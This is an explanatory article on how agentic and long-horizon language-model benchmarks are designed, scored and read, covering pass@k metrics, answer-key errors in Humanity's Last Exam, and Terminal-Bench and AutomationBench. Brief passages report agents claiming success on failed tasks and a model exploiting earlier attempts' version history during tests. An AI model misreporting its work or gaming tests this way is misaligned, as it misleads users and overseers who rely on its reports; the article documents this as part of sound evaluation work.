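# Agentic and long-horizon benchmarks for frontier language models: how they are designed, reported and interpreted

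## What a benchmark score consists of

A language model benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts at them. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish benchmark scores when they release a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. Customers, researchers and governments use these scores to compare models and judge how fast the technology is moving. In older benchmarks, the model receives a question and returns an answer, as in a school exam. Many newer ones test agents, which are language models running in a loop where they can call a tool (such as a command line, web browser or database), see the result and act again. Benchmarks are called "long-horizon" if their tasks take many such steps or would take a human expert hours or days.

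A benchmark score usually appears as a model's name and a percentage, such as "Model X, 54%", but it depends on seven things. The first two are the version of the model and its effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before and during its answer. The third is the harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and limits. The fourth and fifth are the task set and the budget of time, computing power or money. The sixth is the grader, which decides whether each attempt succeeded and may be an answer key, a test program, a person or another model. The seventh is the summary metric, which combines the passes and failures into one number.

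### One task, from instruction to result

The *Overview* in the documentation for Harbor, a framework for running agents, describes a task as a folder with an instruction, an environment and a test script. Each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used set of 89 command-line tasks, has the same three parts plus a reference solution (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026), which proves that the task is possible.

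Suppose one such task has this instruction: "The file /data/access.log holds a day of requests to a website. Write the ten pages with the slowest median response time to /results/slow.csv, slowest first." The environment is a small Linux system containing the log file. The file has a trap in it, because two servers wrote it and one recorded times in milliseconds while the other used seconds. Each attempt is limited to fifteen minutes, two processor cores and four gigabytes of memory. Meridian Labs' *Task Format* puts those limits in a settings file beside the instruction.

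The tester starts the October version of Model X at its high effort setting. The harness passes it the instruction and a tool for running shell commands. Model X reads the first lines of the log, then writes a short script that prints the median for every page. One median is 0.4, while others nearby are 380 and 410. Model X looks into the odd value, finds that the log uses two units, and converts the values to one. It then writes the file and reports that it has finished, nine minutes after the start.

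Different settings could easily have changed the result. At low effort, the model might have stopped at its first output. A harness that trimmed long outputs might have cut off the odd value. A five-minute limit would have ended the attempt before the correction. Engineers at Anthropic argue that two agents with different time limits and resources are not taking the same test, and they found that changing only the machine's resources could move a Terminal-Bench score by several points.

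A separate program, the test runner (some writers also call this a harness), then grades the attempt by copying a folder of tests into the environment and running them. Harbor requires the test script to write its result to a reward file, and here it writes a 1. The tests check slow.csv and do not use the agent's closing message. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, the full record of an attempt, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. The two can differ, as when an agent writes "Your flight has been booked" but the database holds no reservation.

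Grading errors also affect scores. If a task's instruction omitted the path /results/slow.csv but the tests checked for the file there, a correct answer could fail. An audit of Terminal-Bench found faults of this kind. On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 lost marks for answering "96.12" when the grader expected "96.124991…".

Model X makes five attempts at the log task and passes three, a rate of 60%. The tester repeats this for the other 88 tasks, averages all 89 rates and records a score of 54%. That score doesn't show the effort setting, the fifteen minutes or the trimming of outputs, so readers have to look for them elsewhere.

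### From single questions to agents

Early tests needed little of this machinery. NL2Bash (2018) had models translate a sentence into a shell command. *TerminalWorld* (2026) places it at the start of a line that runs through InterCode (2023), where the model got feedback from executing its command, to the long tasks of Terminal-Bench. A change in grading made longer tasks possible. Most graders of machine-written code used to compare its text with a reference answer, which works badly because many different programs can do the same job. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) ran the code instead in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Their HumanEval benchmark has 164 short programming problems with an average of 7.7 tests each, and any program that passes the tests counts as correct. Once graders could check what a program did rather than how it was written, tasks could grow to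 repairing faults in published software or building an operating system kernel from source. There was also pressure for longer tasks because models were reaching the top of the short tests and developers were building products in which a model works over many turns. In such products an early mistake can spoil everything after it, which a test with one question and one answer cannot detect.

### Several attempts, one number

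A model's output varies from run to run, so the summary metric has to deal with repeated attempts. Three are common:

- pass@1 is the share of tasks solved on a single attempt, often averaged over several runs.
- pass@k is the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts.
- pass^k ("pass hat k") is the share of tasks solved in all of k attempts.

A steady agent that solves the same 60% of tasks on every run, and never solves the rest, has the same 60% average as an erratic agent with a 60% chance of solving each task on every run.

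| | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Erratic agent | 60% | 97.4% | 13.0% |

The erratic agent fails four times in a row with probability 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, so it succeeds at least once in four attempts 97.4% of the time. It succeeds all four times with probability 0.6⁴, or 13.0%. A programmer who can rerun the agent and check each result might prefer the erratic agent, but an airline that uses an agent to manage bookings would prefer the steady one because its failures are predictable.

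Testers don't know an agent's true chance of success on a task, only that it passed c times in n attempts. Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k for one task as 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k and estimates it as C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share that contain only successes. Testers then average either estimate over tasks. With six passes in ten attempts and k = 4, only 15 of the 210 possible choices are all passes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 7.1%. Raising the observed pass rate of 0.6 to the fourth power gives 13.0%, but this method overestimates on average because a lucky run of attempts raises the result by more than an equally unlucky run lowers it.

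A high pass@k is useful only if someone can tell which attempt is correct. One of Chen and colleagues' models solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with a single attempt and 77.5% when the researchers used the tests to select from a hundred attempts. When they selected without the tests, taking the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%.

τ-bench illustrates pass^k. In its tasks, an agent serves a customer played by another language model, and the grader compares the final database with the correct one. An agent built on GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model in mid-2024, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but it solved only about 25% of them all eight times when it repeated them. With a 61% chance on every task, it would have solved about 2% all eight times, so there must have been a core of tasks that it solved nearly every time. Pass^k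 does not show which tasks those are. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that pass^k is an aggregate, so it can barely change even as an agent grows more consistent on some tasks and less so on others.

### Validity, contamination, held-out sets and saturation

Validity is the degree to which a score supports a claim based on it. A score can therefore be better evidence for a modest claim than for an ambitious one. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 53.4% of the papers offered at least some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review stops at 2024, so its findings apply more to question-and-answer tests than to the agent benchmarks of the past two years.

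Validity can fail in more ways when a benchmark tests agents. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) checks for two kinds of validity. Task validity requires that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity requires that the grader records a pass if and only if the agent completed the task. If the tests for the log task only checked that slow.csv had ten rows, they would lack outcome validity because an agent could pass with the wrong rows. The airline half of τ-bench had a problem with task validity. Some of its customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct result is an untouched database. An agent that did nothing therefore passed 38% of the tasks, compared with 35% for the agent built on GPT-4o.

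Contamination is the exposure of a model to test questions or answers, either in training or during the test. Models were probably exposed to GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school maths problems, during training. Bean and colleagues note that they do markedly worse on newly written problems of the same kind. Contamination during a test is a newer worry, because an agent can search for answers while it works. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw its Claude model gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. Contamination can also happen more slowly, without a leak, when developers keep whichever training methods raise the score on a popular benchmark and their models end up fitted to it.

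The usual defence is a held-out set, test items that the benchmark's owner keeps private so that nobody can train a model on them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. However, outsiders cannot check a private set for faults. Zhu and colleagues could find the faults in τ-bench because its tasks and code were public.

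A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found saturation in nearly half of 60 benchmarks, more often in older ones. They saw little protection from private test sets, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had one, so this evidence is thin. They distinguish saturation from stagnation, where the top models are equally hard to tell apart but score well below the ceiling.

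Their index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and the fifth-best model divided by the statistical error of that gap. It approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its error. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, the researchers replace the number of questions with its square root when they calculate the error. If the two models score 90% and 86% on a test of 400 questions, the calculation uses 20 and the index is 0.86, in their "high" band. With the full 400 it would be 0.05, or "low". On the researchers' own data, the two versions ranked the benchmarks similarly (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band. The finding about age therefore depends less on this choice than the figure of "nearly half" does. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which the top five models all score 20% would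 count as saturated, even though most of it remains unsolved.

### Three claims

Someone who cites Model X's 54% could be making any of three claims. The first is only that this system, with this harness and these limits, passed 54% of its attempts at these 89 tasks. The second is that Model X has a general ability, such as skill at command-line work. The third is that it will do well in use, for example at a company that gives it real servers to look after. People often switch between these claims, but each needs some evidence that the others do not.

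To accept the claim about the results on the 89 tasks, readers need a record of the settings and some assurance that the passes were real. Anthropic's rule is not to take a score at face value until someone has examined the test and read some transcripts.

A benchmark score supports a claim about a general ability only if the tasks represent others that were not run. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different sample of questions would have produced a different score, so a difference between two models can be reliable for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy. Wider error bars do not correct for an unrepresentative choice of tasks. Bean and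 colleagues found that at least 27% of benchmarks drew partly on whatever material was easy to get. They give the example of a maths exam that forbids calculators and therefore uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score does not show how well a model handles harder numbers. The validity of a benchmark also depends on which ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school maths but are more doubtful about its use as a test of logical reasoning.

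Even people who build benchmarks disagree about how well a score predicts performance in real use. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research group Epoch AI, holds that a model which does well on a benchmark will do well on similar tasks, barring outright cheating, and that people who expected more misunderstood what a benchmark measures. His colleague Tom Adamczewski agrees about similar tasks but asks what counts as similar. In 2020, Adamczewski would have predicted that an AI able to answer expert-level science questions would change the economy far more than such systems did, and he suspects that no benchmark will capture all the complexity of long real-world work. His question seems harder to answer than Burnham's, because nobody has a measure of similarity that would determine in advance which jobs a score covers. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks in the review by Bean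 and colleagues used complete real-world tasks, and *TerminalWorld* similarly criticizes terminal benchmarks for using tasks that often differ from what developers routinely do.

The claim about use needs evidence from actual working conditions. For Model X, that evidence might be a month of a company's own log files and a count of the reports that an engineer had to redo.

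## Tests of scientific knowledge and reasoning

Exams are the simplest tests of scientific ability. Models usually take them without search or other tools. AI companies still quote scores on two exams, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. The scores are easy to misread because they depend on guessing, mistakes in the answer key and how the organisers chose the questions.

### GPQA Diamond

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A") in 2023 as a set of questions that clever people outside the field could not answer with a search engine. People who had a doctorate in biology, physics or chemistry, or were working towards one, wrote four-option questions in their own field. Two other experts in that field then tried each question, as did three non-experts who were experts in other fields. The non-experts could search the web freely and spent an average of more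 than half an hour on each question. GPQA Diamond consists of the 198 questions that most of the non-experts got wrong and on which both experts agreed with the answer key, sometimes only after reading the explanation.

*AI Model Evaluations*, a catalogue by Artificial Analysis, a company that runs benchmarks independently of AI developers, lists the human baselines for these 198 questions as 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts. Those figures are for the larger collection that Diamond comes from. On Diamond itself, the same experts scored about 81% and the same non-experts about 22%. Both Diamond scores are biased as baselines because these people's answers decided which questions went into the set. The non-experts scored below the 25% expected from blind guessing because Rein and colleagues kept the questions that the non-experts had missed. When OpenAI gave Diamond to a new group of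 PhD holders in 2024, they scored about 70%.

Models have since passed all of these figures. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, lists six models with scores from 92.6% (Claude Fable 5) to 96.0% (GPT-6 Astra). The gap between the highest and lowest scores is about seven of the 198 questions, so Diamond is saturated.

A multiple-choice score also includes lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly among four options on the rest. Its score is s = k + (1 − k)/4, which gives k = (s − 0.25)/0.75. A score of 90% implies that the model knows about 87% of the answers, and 96% implies about 95%. The correction is much larger for low scores, and reduces the non-experts' 34% on the larger collection to 12%.

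Blind guessing is only an assumption, though. A model that could always rule out two of the four options, and guessed between the other two, would need to answer only 80% of the questions from knowledge to score 90%. But question writers choose attractive wrong options, so a model may do worse than chance on the questions it can't answer from knowledge. If it got all of those wrong, a score of 90% would mean that it had answered 90% from knowledge. A more careful reading of the 90% is therefore that the model answered between 80% and 90% from knowledge.

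### Humanity's Last Exam

Diamond and similar tests were nearing saturation by 2024, so the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, built a much harder exam. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced it, and a revised account appeared in *Nature* as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The exam has 2,500 public questions in over a hundred subjects, plus a held-out set. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, biology and medicine 11%, and chemistry 7%. One question asks how many paired tendons are supported by a small bone embedded in a hummingbird's tail muscles.

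Nearly 1,000 people wrote the questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and made everyone with an accepted question a co-author. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options. The rest need a short exact answer, and a language model judges whether a response matches the answer key.

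Before submitting a question, each writer had to test it on leading models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two more for questions without images. An exact-answer question went forward only if every model failed it, while a multiple-choice question could go forward if one model answered correctly. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this screening. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant field then helped the writers improve the questions, and a second round of review chose the final set. Phan and colleagues report no score for human test-takers, and one person could hardly take an exam that ranges from Biblical Hebrew syllables to category theory. Phrases such as "expert level" therefore refer to the people who wrote the questions, not to a measured human result.

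### What the filter does to later comparisons

The model filter makes the exam hard, but it also gives the models used for filtering unfairly low scores. Suppose models A and B can each solve 20% of 1,000 submitted questions, and their successes are unrelated. If the organisers drop the 200 questions that A solved, A will score close to zero on the remaining 800 while B will still score 20%, so B will look far better even though the two are equally able.

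In the *Nature* account, the four main models used to filter the questions score between 2.7% (GPT-4o) and 8.0% (o1). Phan and colleagues say that these scores are low partly by design, and are above zero only because a model's answers vary between runs and it sometimes guesses correctly. They warn against reading much into small changes near zero. It is hard to measure how much the filtering lowered the scores, but DeepSeek R1 provides a rough check. It came from the same period and was not used in the filter, yet it scored only 8.5% on the questions without images. Models of that generation evidently failed many of the same questions, so the later rise to over 50% must be mostly real improvement, although it started from an artificially low score.

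The filter also increases the share of questions with wrong answer keys. When the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question passes the filter. Suppose writers submit 10,000 questions, of which 300 have wrong keys, and the models can solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter removes 7,760 of the 9,700 sound questions and leaves 1,940. All 300 questions with wrong keys pass, assuming that no model happens to match a wrong key. Their share rises from 3% of the submissions to 13% of the remaining questions.

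### How many keys are wrong

The later expert review was not designed to catch these mistakes. Reviewers did not have to check every solution in full, and they spent only a few minutes on each question, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. After release, the organisers paid for reports of errors and looked for questions that a model could answer only with web search. In April 2025, Scale AI announced a cut to 2,500 questions, which removed flagged errors and easily searchable questions.

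In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for reading scientific literature, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used one of its own agents to search for evidence and had independent specialists review answers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos attributes the high error rate to the rule that a question could be included only if frontier models failed it.

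The organisers had run their own audits, recruiting students from leading US universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. They used the results to remove or revise similar questions, then repeated the audit on a new sample of 200. Phan and colleagues estimated the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4% for the public set. With a sample of 200, the true rate could plausibly be between 10% and 20%.

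Their reply to FutureHouse rests on a further review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. When they counted a question as wrong if a single reviewer objected, the rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result. They argue that one reviewer is not enough, because in several cases only one person knew of the decades-old paper or basic concept that settled the matter. They also say that some answers come from the question writers' own unpublished experiments, and that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the listed options, which may not be the best answer to an open question.

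The use of single reviewers explains most of the gap between 18% and 29%. The defence of unpublished results is weaker. An answer that outsiders cannot check may be correct, but a model that relies on the published literature will be marked wrong, and readers of the score cannot tell whether it should have been. Even by the organisers' lower figure, around one answer in six is in dispute.

### Repairing the exam

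The largest check, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and explanation. The researchers also compared the answer key with eight attempts by each of several models, and their own experts made the final decisions. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two independent teams proposed repairs to questions that looked fixable, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are labelled "uncertain" because the researchers lacked the evidence or expertise to settle them. Many of these are in physics, engineering and the humanities.

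One repaired question concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose words for the main model to accept or reject. The question asked what share of proposals the main model would accept if the same model played both roles. The answer key gave slightly less than 100%, because graphics chips introduce small rounding differences, but the correct theoretical answer is 100%.

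Many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the explanation, which does not affect a score, so 1,143 is not the number of wrong keys. Zhai and colleagues therefore also tested models on just the questions where they had changed the problem or the answer. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on those questions and from 33.4% to 43.3% on the whole exam, again without images. If the changed questions account for all of the gain on the whole exam, they must make up about 26% of its questions (9.95/38.04). The results for most of the other models give nearly the same share.

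The repairs raised the scores of all seven models in the results table by 8 to 12 points without changing their order. The mistakes had therefore distorted the models' absolute scores more than their ranking. They had also widened some gaps, and Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7.1 points to 4.9 after the repairs. The new scores may be too high, because the repair teams could see models' answers and used models to suggest some of the corrections, which could have pulled doubtful answer keys towards the answers that models tend to give. The researchers also work for Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested, although Qwen3-Max gained no more than its rivals.

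### The ceiling that wrong keys impose

A model that answers every question correctly still loses marks where the answer key is wrong. If 15.4% of the answers are wrong, as the organisers' figure suggests, the maximum score on Humanity's Last Exam is about 85%. Zhai and colleagues changed 26% of the questions. If all of those were unanswerable as first written, the maximum would be 74%, but it is probably higher because some of the changes only repaired notation.

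A score can be corrected in the same way. According to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the highest score without tools in August 2026 was 55.5%, by Claude Fable 5. If models never match a wrong key, accuracy on sound questions is the score, s, divided by 1 − e, which gives 66% with the organisers' error rate and 75% with the higher one. But models do sometimes match flawed keys, and if they do so at a rate m, accuracy on sound questions is (s − e·m)/(1 − e). The best models that Zhai and colleagues tested scored about 20% on the flawed questions before repair. Using that figure for m, with e = 26%, lowers the 75% to 68%.

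This matters more as scores rise. The highest score in OpenAI's September 2026 table is 65.0%, by Claude Fable 5.1 with tools. Errors in the answer key may leave room for only 10 to 20 points of improvement, rather than 35. On GPQA Diamond, a model that scores 96% has matched 96% of the answer keys, so at most 4% of them can be wrong, unless the model learned some wrong answers from the public test or matched them by chance.

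Several cleaned versions of Humanity's Last Exam now exist. FutureHouse released a vetted set of chemistry and biology questions called HLE Bio/Chem Gold, and the exam's organisers announced HLE-Rolling, a version they will keep updating. HLE-Diamond is a refined set of 1,000 questions, 500 on reasoning and 500 on knowledge. Artificial Analysis runs it without giving models tools and has moved the original exam to its list of older tests. Claude Fable 5.2 led on HLE-Diamond on November 17, 2026, with GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

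Scores from these versions are not interchangeable. Even for the original exam, Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* says that people mix results from the full exam with those from the text-only questions, and that many leaderboards leave out agents with tools. Tools make a visible difference. Claude Fable 5 scored 63.8% with them in OpenAI's table, about eight points above its result without them, though different testers ran the two tests.

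### Scoring what a model doesn't know

On an ordinary exam, a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank, so a model should always guess. Humanity's Last Exam partly addresses this by asking for a confidence level with each answer. Answers given with 50% confidence should be right half the time, and the calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. As reported in *Nature*, this error was 89 points for GPT-4o and 50 for GPT-5. Mistakes in the answer key also distort the measure, because a model that is confident and correct gets marked wrong and looks overconfident. GPT-5.2's calibration error on the revised questions fell from 63 to 28 points after the corrections.

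AA-Omniscience is a closed-book test of factual recall in economically important fields, with 3,000 questions, most of them private. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists accuracy and hallucination rate separately. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than declining to answer, out of all those it did not get right. If two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and one gives wrong answers to the other 400, its hallucination rate is 100%. If the other gives 160 wrong answers and says 240 times that it doesn't know, its rate is 40%. The models have the same accuracy, but a doctor looking up a dose would much prefer the second because it gives fewer wrong answers.

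On November 17, 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% at its highest effort setting, and GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%. The rate is the percentage of false answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly. If Astra's accuracy were 60%, for example, it would have given false answers to 59% of the remaining 40%, or about 24% of all questions. Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 on accuracy, so a model can answer more questions correctly than almost all of its rivals and still give false answers to most of the remaining questions.

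### Problems closer to research

CritPt uses research-style physics problems instead of exam questions. The second version has 70 problems, each made up of several parts, and Artificial Analysis uses the 40 hardest. Answers are numbers, formulas or short Python functions, which a model is much less likely to guess correctly than the answer to a four-option question. The correct answers are private, and the benchmark's owners run a server that grades each submission. Unlike the original, the second version lets models run code on a computer with no internet access, so scores on the two versions measure different things. On November 17, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the 40 hardest problems, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

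Terminal-Bench-Science consists of tasks that researchers contribute from their own scientific projects, which an agent has to complete on the command line. In one task, the agent receives a season of satellite images of 40 lakes on the Greenland ice sheet and a written labelling protocol, and must work out how each lake drained. Other tasks involve ranking models that predict gene behaviour, or proving a theorem in a form that a computer can check. As in Terminal-Bench, a program grades the resulting files, but here it runs in a separate environment from the agent's. Before accepting a task, reviewers also check whether an agent that tries to cheat can fool the tests.

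The Terminal-Bench team received 920 proposals and accepted 70 tasks for version 0.1, released in August 2026. Claude Opus 5 had the top score at launch, 30.0%. By October 24, GPT-6 Astra had reached 68.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 63.3%, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science*. GPT-6.2 Astra led in Artificial Analysis' own runs on November 17.

The jump from 30% to 68% in about a month (GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3) partly reflects the same filtering problem as in Humanity's Last Exam. Reviewers rejected tasks that frontier systems could already solve easily, using Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for calibration, which lowered those two models' scores relative to those of newer models. But this filtering cannot account for most of the jump, because several models not used for calibration, such as Grok 4.6 at 7.1%, scored far lower than either.

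### From exam results to research

Phan and colleagues say that a high score on their exam would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own. OpenAI's September 2026 table allows a rough test of this claim because it includes results for the same models on exams and on Terminal-Bench-Science.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 |
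|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 57.2% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | not given | 22.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 65.0% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 63.6% | 30.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 63.8% | 21.4% |

The five models are within four points of each other on GPQA Diamond, but the best completes three times as many scientific tasks as the worst. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 have the same Diamond score but are more than 20 points apart on the tasks. The mismatch is greater for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 95.3% on Diamond, the second-highest result in OpenAI's table, but 12.4% on Terminal-Bench-Science in Snorkel AI's listing. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam are no better a guide to performance on the tasks. GPT-6 Astra has the lowest exam score of the four models that have one, but the highest score on the tasks.

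The exact numbers warrant some caution because Snorkel AI lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 40%, well below the 52.6% in OpenAI's table, and the agents ran in different harnesses. The table also provides little information about weaker models. All five models in it know nearly everything that Diamond can test, so their results on the tasks must differ for some other reason. A model that scored 40% on Diamond would probably fail the tasks for lack of knowledge. A low exam score is therefore still evidence of weak research ability, although high scores no longer help distinguish between models.

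GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. People would not have picked it out as the model to do this from its score on Humanity's Last Exam, where two in five questions are mathematical. Exams also resemble research more closely in mathematics than in any other subject, because the work needs no instruments or samples and a proof can be checked. On Terminal-Bench-Science, GPT-6 Astra passed 80% of its attempts at mathematical tasks but only about 59% in each of the life sciences and the physical sciences.

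These tests leave out much of science. Researchers have to decide which questions are worth asking and when to give up on one, whereas exam questions are already chosen and have known answers. Terminal-Bench-Science drops the exam format but still starts from a task that a scientist has defined, and its creators expect people to keep forming hypotheses and interpreting results. *SciPredict* tests one missing skill, predicting the outcomes of practical experiments, with 405 questions in physics, biology and chemistry. Scientists need this skill to choose which experiments are worth running, and knowing published results is of limited help when nobody has run the experiment yet.

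## Multistep workflows graded by a program

In a workflow benchmark, an agent has to change something, such as a set of files, a customer's booking or a spreadsheet, and a program then checks the result. The log task in which Model X had to list the slowest web pages has the usual design, with a sealed environment, an instruction, and tests that run after the agent stops. "Sealed" means that every attempt starts from an identical copy of the environment and that, ideally, the agent cannot affect a real customer or server.

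This design suits tasks that can be completed in many ways but have a result a program can check. Grading takes few resources and is repeatable. However, the score's accuracy depends on the checks, which may miss things their writers didn't anticipate.

### Six checks on one deal

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) comes from Zapier, a company whose software connects other companies' business applications. It is designed to test whether a model can work across several applications, find the right commands in each, and follow company policy, a combination that earlier tests rarely required.

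Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a task in which a company has just closed a deal with Meridian Corp. The agent must mark the deal as won, notify the right team, confirm the customer's tier, convert currencies if necessary and check for open support problems. The simulated company has three customers with "Meridian" in their names. Its spreadsheet holds an old exchange rate of 1.10 and a newer one of 1.30, so the €120,000 deal is worth $156,000. An old row lists the customer as mid-market, and a newer row lists it as enterprise. The rules on which team to notify are in an email that the agent's instructions don't mention. A critical support case is also open under the customer's parent company, so the agent must notify a second team about the deal.

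The grader then runs six checks on the company's records and ignores the agent's closing message. Three are positive: the right deal is marked as won, the executive team has an email with the correct amount and tier, and the support team has the same details. The other three are negative and fail if a notice went to any of three teams that a careless agent might have picked. These negative checks are guardrails, which limit what the agent may do while pursuing its goal.

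An attempt passes only if all six checks pass. If each check earned a sixth of the credit instead, an agent that marked the deal as won and emailed every team would get half the credit, and so would an agent that did nothing. Under the strict rule both get zero, and an agent that breaches one guardrail fails the whole task. Zapier records the share of checks passed, but only as a diagnostic.

One drawback of requiring every check to pass is that the score doesn't distinguish a nearly correct attempt from a complete failure. The score also falls quickly as checks are added. An agent that passes each check 95% of the time, independently, would complete only 74% of tasks with six checks (0.95⁶).

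The decision to ignore the agent's closing message seems well founded. Zapier found that Claude Opus had reported success in 72% of its failed attempts, GPT-5.4 in 84% and Gemini in 91%.

### What the agents work on

Terminal-Bench takes its tasks from command-line work such as system administration, security and data science. It comes with a reference harness, Terminus 2, which testers can use to compare models on the same software, as *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* does. No frontier agent reached 65% on version 2.0 in *Terminal-Bench* (2026), the paper that presented it. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 87.4% on the repaired version 2.1, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. (Snorkel AI, a data company, helped with the repairs.)

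The Terminal-Bench team responded with version 3.0, a harder set of 74 tasks in seven domains, on which the best models initially scored about 34%. Version 4.0 repaired some tasks, removed saturated ones and reset the limits on time, processors and memory. To choose the new limits, the team ran the tasks with far more resources than they should need, then picked a level that did not affect the results.

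In Snorkel AI's listing, the best score is 42.7% on version 3.0 and 64.8% on version 4.0. The difference doesn't measure progress, because two different models achieved those scores on different tasks under different limits. Removing saturated tasks actually lowers scores. For example, an agent that passes 50 of 74 tasks scores 68%. Without 14 tasks that every agent passes, the same agent would pass 36 of 60, or 60%.

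SWE-bench Verified tests code repair. Its 500 tasks come from reported faults that programmers later fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the agent receives the text of the report and the code from before the fix. It never sees the two groups of tests that grade its repair. The first group fails on the old code and should pass after the repair, while the second passes on the old code and should still pass, to check that the repair broke nothing else.

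τ-bench, the customer-service test that introduced pass^k, gives the agent a written policy on matters such as refunds and exchanges. Its successor, τ²-bench (2025), adds telecoms support, where the customer also has to do things, such as restarting a phone, and the agent has to talk them through it.

OSWorld tests computer use. The agent sees a desktop, controls it with a mouse and keyboard, and may have to move between a browser, a spreadsheet and a folder of files. The current version, OSWorld 2.0, has 108 long workflows and allows up to 500 steps on each.

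In AutomationBench, the agent works through commands instead of a screen. It has one tool for searching the descriptions of about 500 commands in 47 simulated applications and another for running them, and it can't ask questions. EvalScope's *AutomationBench* lists 600 public tasks, 100 for each of six business functions, but the leaderboard uses a separate held-out set of 657.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score | Date and source |
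|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 74 in version 3.0, before later changes | 71.2% (Copilot Fusion) | Late 2026, Snorkel AI |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 80.9% | February 2026, OpenAI |
| τ-bench | 115 retail, 50 airline | 61% retail, 35% airline (GPT-4o) | 2024, Yao and colleagues |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 | 44.3% (Claude Opus 5) | Late 2026, Snorkel AI |
| AutomationBench 1.0.6 | 657 held-out | 43.3% to 68.0%, depending on the business function | Late 2026, Zapier |

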